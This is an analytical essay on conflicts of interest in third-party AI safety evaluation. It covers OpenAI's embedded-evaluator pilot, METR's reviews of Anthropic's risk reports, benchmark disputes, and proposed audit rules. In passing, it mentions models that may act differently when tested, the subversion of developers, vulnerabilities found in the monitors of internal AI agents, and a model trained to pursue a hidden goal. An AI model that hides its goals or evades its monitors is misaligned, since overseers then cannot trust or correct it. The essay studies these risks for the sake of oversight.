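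Transluce can ask for more access during the six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) reports that Apollo has similar rights and calls them "meta-transparency". The 2025 contracts have confidential terms, and the published excerpts contain no such provision.

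OpenAI can ask both groups to remove confidential information from their reports. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo Research as saying that this information may include the evidence behind a conclusion, but that OpenAI can't request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. The rule should prevent the most blatant censorship, but it will be harder to enforce when a fact is both embarrassing and confidential, as many facts about the training of a new model would be.

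The tightest restriction in Transluce's agreement concerns internal-only models, which OpenAI uses but has not released. Transluce will examine at least one but can't publish any results about it. If the worst finding concerns a model that OpenAI never releases, the public won't hear of it. Drug companies created a similar gap by leaving disappointing trials unpublished. Here, though, someone outside the research team will see the whole record, because Transluce will give an unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

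The same committee is the final step in a dispute. If Transluce objects to a redaction or a refusal of access, it goes first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the committee. If that fails, it can raise the matter with the committee directly. Transluce describes the committee as independent, and the committee may well be willing to overrule the executives, but the process does not include a court, a regulator or anyone else outside OpenAI and the foundation that oversees it.

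In September, OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessments, one of which was to allow time to fix problems before a report comes out (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers commonly allow this so that attackers can't exploit a flaw before its owner repairs it. A delay is harder to justify when the finding is about how a company behaves, since publishing it gives attackers nothing to exploit.

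### Whether the pilot keeps Altman's promise

Transluce, one of the evaluators, says its access "is not comparable to" that of an employee. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees.

OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Its head of frontier assurance, Lama Ahmad, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Assessors can have such access even if their project is narrow. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents the pilot as meeting its White House Accord commitments, which is plausible, but does not mention Altman's stronger promise.

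On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo Research's assignment. According to Alex Meinke, who leads research at Apollo, OpenAI took the work to include only a single part of the training of a single model. OpenAI said Apollo would get staff support, computing power, and access to models, training records and monitoring information.

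Apollo set out to test several claims, including that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers and that no model attempted it during internal use. One clear counterexample would refute either claim, but only a broad search could support it, so the scope of the assessment matters a great deal. Suppose training has 20 stages and something goes wrong in one of them. An assessor who can examine only one stage, chosen at random, will miss the problem 95% of the time. If the developer chooses the stage, the result may be even less informative. A report of "no evidence found" would then be accurate but still mislead anyone who skipped the section on limits.

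### Employees who talk to evaluators

Employees can tell an evaluator where to look, and Von Arx told NPR that they "help you find your blind spots". In the OpenAI pilot, Apollo Research can speak freely only with employees the company has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, but employees who fear for their jobs may still hesitate to approach an evaluator who has to report the contact.

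Apollo also can't publish what it learns from these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from careless or mistaken remarks, but also lets it withhold accurate ones by declining to confirm them. Apollo can then report only that OpenAI declined. At Anthropic, where staff may treat the METR team as colleagues, an employee has less to consider before raising a concern.

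### Donors and former colleagues

Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher and critic of these evaluators, thinks their conflicts of interest begin before they sign any contract with a developer. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that wants developers to rely on "meaningfully independent" evaluators. He argues that many of its members are closely connected to AI companies, because billionaires who invest in those companies also fund the charities that fund the evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators.

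His examples include Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, then ran AI programmes at the charity Longview Philanthropy, and now heads the evaluator Guidelight. Another is Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member who was also a founding adviser to Transluce.

METR refuses donations from employees of the leading AI companies, but this rule doesn't cover investors. METR's supporters include Schmidt Sciences, which Eric Schmidt co-founded, and donors who follow the recommendations of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main funder is Jaan Tallinn. Schmidt and Tallinn both invested in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, according to the company's announcement at the time.

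Bak-Coleman then applies METR's own test for a conflict, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less. He asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the money reached the inspectors through a charity. He anticipates the objection that donors have given their shares away and former employees have sold theirs, and replies that his complaint is about the structure and how it looks to the public, regardless of individual intentions.

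This argument is persuasive about public trust but weaker as evidence that the evaluations are wrong. A map of shared donors and past employers shows possible influence, and Bak-Coleman, who built his with a lot of help from AI, says it is not exhaustive. The direction of the influence is also unclear, so readers would not know which way to correct for it. A donor with shares in Anthropic gains from reassuring reports, but many of these donors give because they fear AI, and a nonprofit that raises money to study a danger has some reason to find it.

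The overlap may do more harm by leading evaluators to overlook the same problems. Several evaluators are more useful than one only if they make different mistakes. If METR, Transluce and the others share donors, advisers and a general view of what could go wrong, their agreement may be less reassuring than it seems.

### The case for accepting the terms

The evaluators' best argument for accepting these conditions is that testing from outside misses too much. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may come from models that a company uses internally, long before release. Others depend on how the company monitors its models and responds to warning signs, which evaluators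 cannot learn by questioning a model. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently.

This is a strong case for access. It also makes the ban on publishing results about internal-only models look worse, because outsiders have the least chance of examining those models in any other way.

Refusing money is the evaluators' main safeguard, and METR says independent funding helps keep its research accurate. Refusing money removes the fee as a motive, but it doesn't give sceptical readers everything they would want, such as the chance to repeat a test. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. Hugging Face is itself in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

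Mowshowitz points out that nobody was forcing OpenAI to admit anyone, and he thinks people should welcome the pilot while saying plainly that it falls short of the promise. Apollo Research went ahead even though it had said the terms did not meet its own standard for a credible embedded evaluation. If it had refused, it would have learned less, and OpenAI could have looked for a less demanding evaluator. But accepting lets OpenAI say that a respected outsider is checking its models. Whether Apollo was right to accept depends largely on how prominently its reports describe what it couldn't examine.

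Transluce has another reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. The two intend to carry out a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but have not settled the details, so Transluce will be writing its first report while OpenAI decides how much access to give it next time. Italian auditors were in a similar position while a client could still reappoint them, and companies' accounts were more cautious once reappointment was no longer possible.

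## Whether dependence on developers has changed AI evaluation results

Nobody appears to have published a study comparing developer-paid and independent evaluations of the same AI system. Drug researchers have hundreds of trials of the same pairs of drugs, and the Gujarat study had back-checks, but AI researchers have no equivalent. One reason is that outsiders can't test an unreleased model without the developer's permission. Another is that nobody knows the right answer to many of the questions AI evaluators ask.

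The available evidence is indirect. Evaluators, including METR, have sometimes publicly criticised the companies they depend on, and have sometimes described how that dependence affected their work.

### METR's disagreements with Anthropic

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and it has given METR unredacted versions to review. In October 2025, METR reviewed the first report, which covered the risk that models would sabotage people's work (METR, 2025). METR said at the time that its methods would not hold up if a developer tried to game the review.

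METR's review in May 2026 was tougher. Anthropic had argued in a February report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development, based partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument also left out the danger that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and said it would probably have disagreed with that conclusion based on the report's evidence alone.

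METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. That evidence included METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

Anthropic planned to revise the report in response, so METR published one review of the original and another of the expected revision, and told readers to rely on the first. Publishing only the second would have hidden the mistakes. METR (2026) had also published two versions of its review of an Anthropic sabotage report in March.

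In November, METR questioned a conclusion in Anthropic's August risk report, as well as the evidence for it. The report said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup of just under two times, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

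The difference mattered because Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

These reviews are good evidence that METR will criticise a company it depends on. They are weaker evidence that its judgements are unbiased, because an evaluator who reports only seven out of ten serious problems will still publish plenty of criticism. In both the May and November reviews, METR also accepted Anthropic's main conclusion, that the risk of catastrophe was low. It could have done so because the risk really was low or because it was lenient.

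It also isn't clear that the November finding hurt Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already warned in September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. A finding that Anthropic wanted to deny would be a better test of METR's independence.

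METR's test attacks on companies' security systems have produced findings that the companies have reason to dislike, although they also benefit from being able to fix the problems. In March a METR employee spent three weeks testing the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. In October METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, reported that a similar exercise at OpenAI had also found new vulnerabilities. Nobody knows how many vulnerabilities the testers missed, or whether they would have reported more if they had not needed the companies' cooperation.

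### How METR protected its relationships

In its notes on preparing its Frontier Risk Report, which covered four developers in early 2026, METR wrote that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies. It said this affected both the project's design and smaller decisions along the way.

One of those design decisions let a company withdraw without public notice at any time before it approved the release of its private information. METR also set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, and mentioned redactions in the report only when it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies' abilities or safety. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

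Cutting a weak and marginal claim is ordinary editing. It biases the report if the evaluator holds flattering claims to a lower standard, as with the inspector who repeated only the measurements that failed. Suppose a draft contains five flattering claims and five unflattering ones, all equally weak. If the evaluator cuts three of the unflattering claims and one of the flattering ones, the final report will have four flattering claims and two unflattering ones.

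METR describes this caution only for unflattering claims, so its report may be slightly biased in the companies' favour. But the omitted claims had little bearing on the main assessment, and METR stands by its conclusions. Any such bias probably affects how good the companies look more than the report's conclusions about risk.

The right to withdraw could cause a larger bias, because a company expecting a bad assessment has the most reason to withdraw. All four named companies stayed to the end, so the right didn't hide a bad assessment of any of them. But readers can't tell whether another company joined and then left, so the four may not be typical of the industry.

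METR deserves credit for disclosing this. Readers now know the likely direction of the bias, but they still have no estimate of its size, which they would need to correct for it.

### What Anthropic removed from the November assessment

METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models came from a separate investigation between 12 August and 29 October. The investigation involved about fifteen interviews and a review of internal data, and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

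Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The main public evidence was an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. Anthropic's index scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, but other reasonable ways of analysing the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

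The more informative evidence that Anthropic redacted includes intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how much the company's algorithms had improved, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

The redactions don't seem to have made the conclusion more favourable to Anthropic, since METR could freely publish its main findings. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks METR was implying that the full evidence made a stronger case than the public evidence. If so, the redactions made the acceleration look less certain than METR believed it was. They also prevented other researchers from challenging METR's interpretation of the evidence, which matters because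 METR says much of it could plausibly be read in several ways.

Anthropic also influenced which questions METR could answer. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making its models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so Anthropic wasn't suppressing an unfavourable verdict, but it presumably knew roughly what its own figures would show. Comparing only published verdicts would miss this kind of influence, just as comparing published drug trials misses the trials a company decided not to run.

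One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. The closest evidence on future employment is the study of rating analysts who inflated the ratings of companies they later joined. The METR evaluator turned the job down, which is reassuring, but may still have wanted to please Anthropic while considering it. A reviewer could check the evaluator's calculations but would find it harder to notice a question the evaluator had avoided asking in an interview.

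In September, before the assessment came out, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too close to Anthropic to be independent. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the independence rules for accountants. Gyges also points out that METR has about 35 employees and that Anthropic can remove them at any time.

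The November findings count against the strongest version of this argument, because social ties did not stop METR from publicly questioning Anthropic's account. The point about access is harder to answer, because METR itself says that criticising redactions could affect its future access. Money seems a smaller problem, since METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August and could presumably replace many of the free tokens from developers.

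### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

Two older cases concern benchmarks, whose results are easier to check. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI kept most of the problems private so that AI models could not learn the answers in training. The next month OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, whereas earlier models had solved fewer than 2%.

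Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark only around the time of that announcement. In January 2025, Epoch explained that its contract had prevented earlier disclosure, and admitted that it should have been more open with the mathematicians who wrote the problems. OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions, and had agreed only verbally not to train its models on them.

Epoch tested o3 itself after OpenAI released it in April 2025, and measured a score of about 10%. The lower score doesn't prove that OpenAI cheated, because the released model differed from the one tested in December, and Epoch used a different set of problems and probably less computing power. But Epoch did publish a much lower score than its funder had advertised.

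Epoch also withheld some solutions from OpenAI, which allowed a test of whether OpenAI's access had inflated its scores. A model trained on the answers should do better on the problems OpenAI could see. On the hardest group, however, Epoch later found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro did better on the withheld problems. The two sets may not have been equally difficult, so this comparison can't rule out a small advantage from access. Still, the harm that secrecy did to trust in FrontierMath seems greater than any loss of accuracy from OpenAI's access.

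### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that a few large developers could test many private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, LMArena's ranking site, and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions in the months before it released Llama 4.

This resembles rating shopping and can inflate a score even if every vote is honest. Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good versions, and each gets 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents. Each score would have a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest of the 27 scores would be about 13 points too high on average. New votes after the release would gradually correct that error.

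They would not correct for a version designed to please the voters. In April 2025 Meta advertised the high ranking of an experimental Llama 4 model that it had tuned for conversation. When the version Meta had released was later ranked, it placed far lower. The votes for the experimental version may have been accurate, but customers could learn little from them about the model they could use.

LMArena replied that the paper contained factual errors and misleading claims. It said any developer could submit models for testing, and that one company choosing to submit more of them did not make the system unfair to others. It also said it made no sense to publish scores for models the public could not use. The site continued to offer private testing.

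The reply is reasonable about equal treatment, but it doesn't remove the statistical problem. If every developer could submit 27 versions, the rankings might be fair between companies that submitted the same number, but their initial scores would still be too high. A smaller developer with only one version to test would remain at a disadvantage.

In both cases, the developer gained an advantage without persuading anyone to record a false result. OpenAI had early access to the test, and Meta could choose which result to advertise.

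### Which evaluations outsiders can check

AI evaluations differ greatly in how soon an outsider could discover a mistake.

| Evaluation | When an outsider could show it was wrong | Where bias could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score for a released model | Usually within days, with access to the questions | Choice of model version, settings and published results |
| Search for weaknesses in a security system | Within days for a reported weakness, but perhaps never for a missed one | How hard the evaluator looks, and how serious a weakness seems |
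| Estimate of how much AI speeds up research | Perhaps after months or years, with the company's data | Choice of measures and of the period used for comparison |
| Judgement that the risk of catastrophe is low | Possibly never | The choice of threats, evidence and standard of proof |

The last two kinds deserve the most suspicion, because bank analysts favoured their clients much more in recommendations than in near-term forecasts, which were easier to check. Similarly, an AI evaluator could publish accurate benchmark scores but be too generous in judging what they mean for safety.

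Later events may not help much in judging a risk assessment. Suppose an evaluator puts the chance of a catastrophe in the next year at 1%, when it is really 10%. There is a 90% chance that no catastrophe will happen and the evaluator will seem to have been right. If the risk stayed at 10% a year, it would take 22 years for the chance of at least one catastrophe to reach 90%. That is too long to wait to find out whether the evaluator was biased, and the models would have changed long before then.

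METR's sharpest criticisms in May concerned things that someone with the right documents could verify, such as a miscounted survey answer. These criticisms are therefore better evidence about whether METR checked Anthropic's reasoning independently than about whether it judged the overall risk independently.

### An experiment that could measure the effect

Researchers could test for bias by giving evaluators AI systems with known flaws, as they have already done to study the effect of access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model at Anthropic to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to investigate it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data discovered the goal, but the fourth, which lacked that access, did not.

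To test the effect of payment, researchers could give every team the same systems, time and tools, then randomly assign some teams to be paid by the developer and others to be paid the same fee by a neutral fund. A third group could take no money from the developer but need its permission to join the next round, which would be closer to METR's position. Comparing the three groups would help separate the effect of payment from the effect of depending on the developer for access.

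The main result would be how often each group found and reported the planted flaws. Suppose the independently funded teams did so in 70% of trials and the other teams in 50%. Researchers would need about 90 trials in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference with a standard significance test. They would need about 350 in each group if the other teams' rate were 60%.

Those numbers assume that a different team carries out each trial. There are probably too few qualified teams for that, so each would have to test several systems. A skilled team will tend to do well on all of them, which means that five trials by one team provide less information than five trials by different teams. If the correlation between a team's results is 0.2, then five trials per team would multiply the required number by:

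1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.8

Each group would need about 160 trials, or 33 teams. Researchers could reduce that number by having the same team work under different payment arrangements on different systems, as some audit firms did in Gujarat.

Some of the systems should have no planted flaw, because otherwise a team that flagged every system would get a perfect score. Including sound systems would also help distinguish bias from poor work. Suppose independently funded teams flag 70% of the flawed systems and 20% of the sound ones, while developer-paid teams flag only 50% of the flawed ones. If the developer-paid teams flag about 9% of the sound systems, a standard statistical model implies that they can tell flawed systems from sound ones as well as the independently funded teams can, but require stronger evidence before flagging one. If they flag 20% of the sound systems, they are worse at telling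 the two apart, perhaps because they made less effort.

Researchers should also compare each team's working notes with its final report. A flaw that appears in the notes but not in the report would suggest the team played down something it found. If the flaw appears in neither, the team may not have looked hard enough or may have lacked the skill to find it.

The experiment would probably understate the pressure on real evaluators. Teams would know that researchers were watching them, and a modest fee can't match the value of access to a leading developer's unreleased models. Planted flaws may also be more clear-cut than natural ones, which would leave less room for motivated reasoning. A clear drop in the number of flaws found would therefore be strong evidence that dependence does harm, but finding no difference would be only mildly reassuring.

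## Independence rules for AI evaluators compared with the evidence

Nobody has run an experiment like that, so people writing rules for AI evaluators have to rely on evidence from other fields. Some commitments contain hardly any rules. The White House Accord calls for developers to bring in outside auditors or evaluators, but Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it doesn't define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would gain from stricter standards, but the objection is sound, because developers could keep the promise whether they hired demanding evaluators or lenient ones.

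### Rules the evaluators wrote

The AI Evaluator Forum published its AEF-1 standard in December 2025. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to its *Governance* page, and METR (2025) reported that its staff contributed to the standard, so evaluators had a large part in writing their own rules. AEF-1 prohibits developers from having organisational or financial control over their evaluators. It also requires evaluators to publish a conflict-of-interest policy and disclose any conflicts relevant to an evaluation.

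The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets further conditions for evaluators who work inside a company.

| Condition in the letter | What it should prevent | Evidence from other fields |
|---|---|---|
| No payment that depends on the findings | A direct reward for a favourable report | Agents on a flat fee still favoured their clients |
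| No other significant business with the developer | A reward through another contract | Indian agencies overrated their consulting clients, but most studies of American auditors found no clear effect |
| Only temporary redactions, for narrow reasons | Hiding bad results | Unpublished trials made antidepressants look more effective |
| Funding that would survive a critical report | Fear of losing income | Italian companies' accounts were more cautious once they could no longer reappoint the auditor |
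| Several evaluators at each company | Reliance on one lenient evaluator | Stock analysts became more optimistic when a rival stopped covering a share |

The limit on redactions has the best evidence, because researchers could compare the published antidepressant trials with the full set that the FDA saw. The ban on contingent payment is the easiest condition to meet and probably changes the least, because an evaluator can still hope for more work.

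The letter also asks for the same access that a company gives its highly privileged employees. This should help evaluators find more problems, as private access seems to have helped S&P detect fraud, but it wouldn't make evaluators less biased. It would also require the developer to trust more outsiders with its secrets.

Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* shows how one member applies AEF-1. In 2025, unrestricted personal donations from Anthropic employees made up 32% of Transluce's revenue, and those from OpenAI employees made up 6%. Transluce received nothing directly from either company. The policy allows it to sell evaluations to developers if it discloses the payment, but it had not sold any by November 2026.

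A donor with Anthropic shares would benefit if Transluce evaluated Anthropic leniently or OpenAI harshly. Transluce deserves credit for publishing the percentages, but the disclosure experiments suggest that readers may not adjust for them well. METR avoids this problem by not taking donations from employees of the leading AI companies, although an evaluator that adopted the same rule might lose a third of its income.

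### Job offers, rivals and future access

After Bak-Coleman published his essay on the evaluators' donors and staff, people involved with the Forum pointed him to AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he replied with a list of loopholes. He writes that the AEF-1 checklist covers whether anyone working on an evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor, but not recent jobs, past consulting or pending offers. The scientific journal PNAS treats interests from the previous four years as relevant.

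His examples include METR's November assessment of Anthropic, in which METR answered "No" to the employment question although one team member had been discussing a job at Anthropic. METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, credited a researcher who had recently left OpenAI, but its checklist didn't mention that earlier job.

METR disclosed the job talks elsewhere in the Anthropic assessment. AEF-1's general rule on relevant conflicts arguably covers a pending offer, so the checklist is narrower than the standard. This still matters because an evaluator who feels impartial may not think of a job offer as a conflict unless the checklist includes it. The forensic experts similarly saw allegiance in their colleagues but not in themselves.

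Evidence from other fields gives more reason to worry about evaluators' future jobs than their past ones. Rating analysts inflated the ratings of companies they were about to join, whereas a former employee may be loyal to the old employer or resent it. Adding questions about both to the checklist would take little effort. An evaluator with a pending job offer should also step aside, since disclosure wouldn't remove the temptation to favor the future employer.

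Bak-Coleman also points out that AEF-1 bars control by the company under evaluation but not by its competitors. It would require an evaluator to disclose a rival's stake in it, such as Anthropic's stake in Goodfire if Anthropic still holds it, but would not forbid the stake. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for their treatment guidelines, under which a panel member with ties to the maker of a competing drug can discuss the affected recommendations but can't vote on them. The drug trials support treating ties to rivals as a conflict, because a drug's measured advantage depended most on who funded the trials when the funders were competing companies.

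His hardest objection to answer is that AEF-1 can't address an evaluator's fear of losing future access over anything short of a glowing report. The Forum comes closer in its letter, which requests protection from retaliation, but the protections it spells out cover lawsuits and funding. A developer could keep funding a critic and still choose someone else to evaluate its next model. A fixed appointment of several years, which the developer couldn't end early, would deal with this better than more disclosure, though the developer also couldn't replace a poor evaluator during that time.

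The Forum does not appear to have replied publicly to the second essay, which came out on 3 December.

### Borrowing the rules for financial auditors

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a more complete system, modelled partly on company audits. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that could sell or carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in the demand for audits. However, several of the proposed rules would restrict their own employers.

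Brundage and colleagues want audit firms to avoid depending on any one client for a material share of their revenue. In other fields the benchmark is typically 10% or 15% of annual fees, but they doubt those figures would work for AI because there are so few leading developers. A firm that earned all its revenue from equal client fees would need at least seven clients to stay under 15% and ten to stay within 10%. A firm with five, the number of developers METR has worked with, would get 20% from each. It could reduce that share by taking on smaller AI companies or other kinds of work.

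A firm-wide limit can also miss pressure on individual auditors. Arthur Andersen would have passed either test easily, although its Houston office depended heavily on Enron. Any limit for AI auditors should therefore also apply to the team doing the work. Brundage and colleagues suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, which would put at least one person's reputation at stake.

They would also separate audits from other services such as consulting. The case for this is clearest when a firm helps design a developer's safeguards and then tests them, since a bad result would reflect on the firm's own work. The evidence for a complete ban is weaker, since companies that bought tax services from their auditors had fewer restatements. A sensible rule for AI might ban auditors from designing anything they will later assess but let them do technical work that helps them understand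 the developer's systems.

Cooling-off periods would make people wait before moving between a developer and its auditor, in either direction. Audits would lose expertise as a result, because many of the people qualified to audit an advanced model learned how at one of the companies that build them. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees do narrow technical tasks but not lead the audit. They would also bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit, but let other team members keep theirs if they disclose them. Former employees of private companies may find it hard to sell their shares at short notice.

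The studies of rating analysts support a rule that restricts particular job moves. Banning evaluators from joining a developer soon after evaluating it would remove most of the temptation to favor it, while still letting talented researchers move on to other jobs.

Some of the proposal's less prominent rules address how evidence is selected. Auditors would set their questions and measures before seeing results, as drug researchers do when they register a trial. If a developer refused access without a good reason, the auditor would draw an unfavourable conclusion. Each report would also state one of four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, and only at the highest could an auditor rule out serious deception by the developer. Nobody can yet carry out audits at the top two levels.

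Brundage and colleagues accept that none of this fully solves the problem of a developer choosing and paying its auditor. They want progress on other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026.

### What Illinois and the European Union require

Illinois passed its law, SB 315, in July 2026. From January 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must have an independent audit every year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that neither California's nor New York's AI safety law requires such audits. According to DLA Piper (2026), the developer itself must hire the auditor, who checks compliance with the part of the law on safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they manage catastrophic risks.

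According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. This should rule out auditors who own shares in the developer and developers who have invested in their auditor. It presumably doesn't cover the audit fee or the hope of another contract, because then no paid auditor could qualify. The rule would therefore leave AI auditors under the same pressure from fees and repeat business that company auditors face.

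A favourable audit could be less informative than it sounds for two other reasons. The law requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards and best practices, but Brundage and colleagues found no universally accepted criteria for auditing advanced AI. Developers also write their own frameworks, so an honest auditor could confirm that a company had carefully followed a weak one. Drug trials had a similar problem when they were well run but tested the wrong dose. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* describes a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

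The public will see only a "high-level summary", which the developer must publish within 30 days of receiving the report. Latham & Watkins puts the maximum fine at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The catastrophic risks covered by the law are also rare. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* defines them as incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so an auditor could be too lenient for years before an accident showed it.

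Developers who sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate models that pose systemic risks. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and fail to find one.

The exception for failed searches is realistic while evaluators are scarce, but the developer runs the search and makes the appointment. A company that didn't want a particular critic could decide the critic wasn't qualified. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of a workshop on what the requirement should mean.

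The main alternatives would change who makes the choice, who pays, or both:

| | Who selects the evaluator | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer |
| EU code of practice | The developer | Normally the developer |
| Licensed private verifiers | The developer, from an approved list | The developer |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer | The insurer, out of the developer's premium |
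| Government testing | The government | Usually taxpayers |
| Central pool | The pool | Developers, through a common fund |

### Licensed verifiers who compete

Several American proposals would have the government set safety goals and license private "independent verification organisations" to check whether developers meet them. Developers would choose which organisation checks them. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, from the nonprofit Fathom, argues for this approach, which Fathom has turned into draft legislation. Different bodies would set the standard, build the model and test it. The verifiers would test the models directly instead of checking paperwork, and supporters expect competition to keep their methods up to date.

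The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes the progress of these plans. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House in July, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, who would also report to federal overseers. California's SB 813, which failed this year, would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met an accredited organisation's standards. Connecticut has created a pilot with up to five verifiers, whose certificates will help companies in court but not fully protect them.

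The Institute objects that developers would typically select and pay the verifiers. Evidence from Chile's vehicle tests supports this objection, since competition made the stations there more lenient.

Connecticut's five verifiers could also make something like rating shopping possible. If each has a 20% chance of passing a substandard model by mistake, and their errors are independent, a developer that could try all five and keep quiet about the failures would get at least one certificate 67% of the time. Regulators could prevent this cheaply by requiring verifiers to report every assessment they begin, including those a developer abandons. Developers could still avoid verifiers with a reputation for being strict.

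The proposals also differ on what happens after a model fails. Fathom reports that an earlier federal draft would let attorneys general ask a court to stop a deployment. Anthropic's plan would go further and let the government block or deter one, while OpenAI's would give the government a mainly advisory role. Verifiers have more reason to be accurate when somebody acts on their findings. Gujarat's regulator rarely did so under the old system. But developers also have more reason to look for a lenient verifier when a failed evaluation has greater consequences.

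### Making insurers pay for mistakes

The Institute for Law and AI prefers compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risk has to pay when something goes wrong, whereas a verifier may lose only its reputation. The insurer would therefore want an accurate evaluation and could hire its own experts to get one. The main attraction of the idea is that the evaluator's client would lose money if the evaluation were falsely reassuring.

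Insurance should work best for accidents that are common and small enough for insurers to learn from. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage, and its policy pays at most $5 billion. The premium would reflect the insurer's expected claims of $50 million a year, not the expected damage of $1 billion. The insurer would also have no financial reason to distinguish a $5 billion accident from a $100 billion one.

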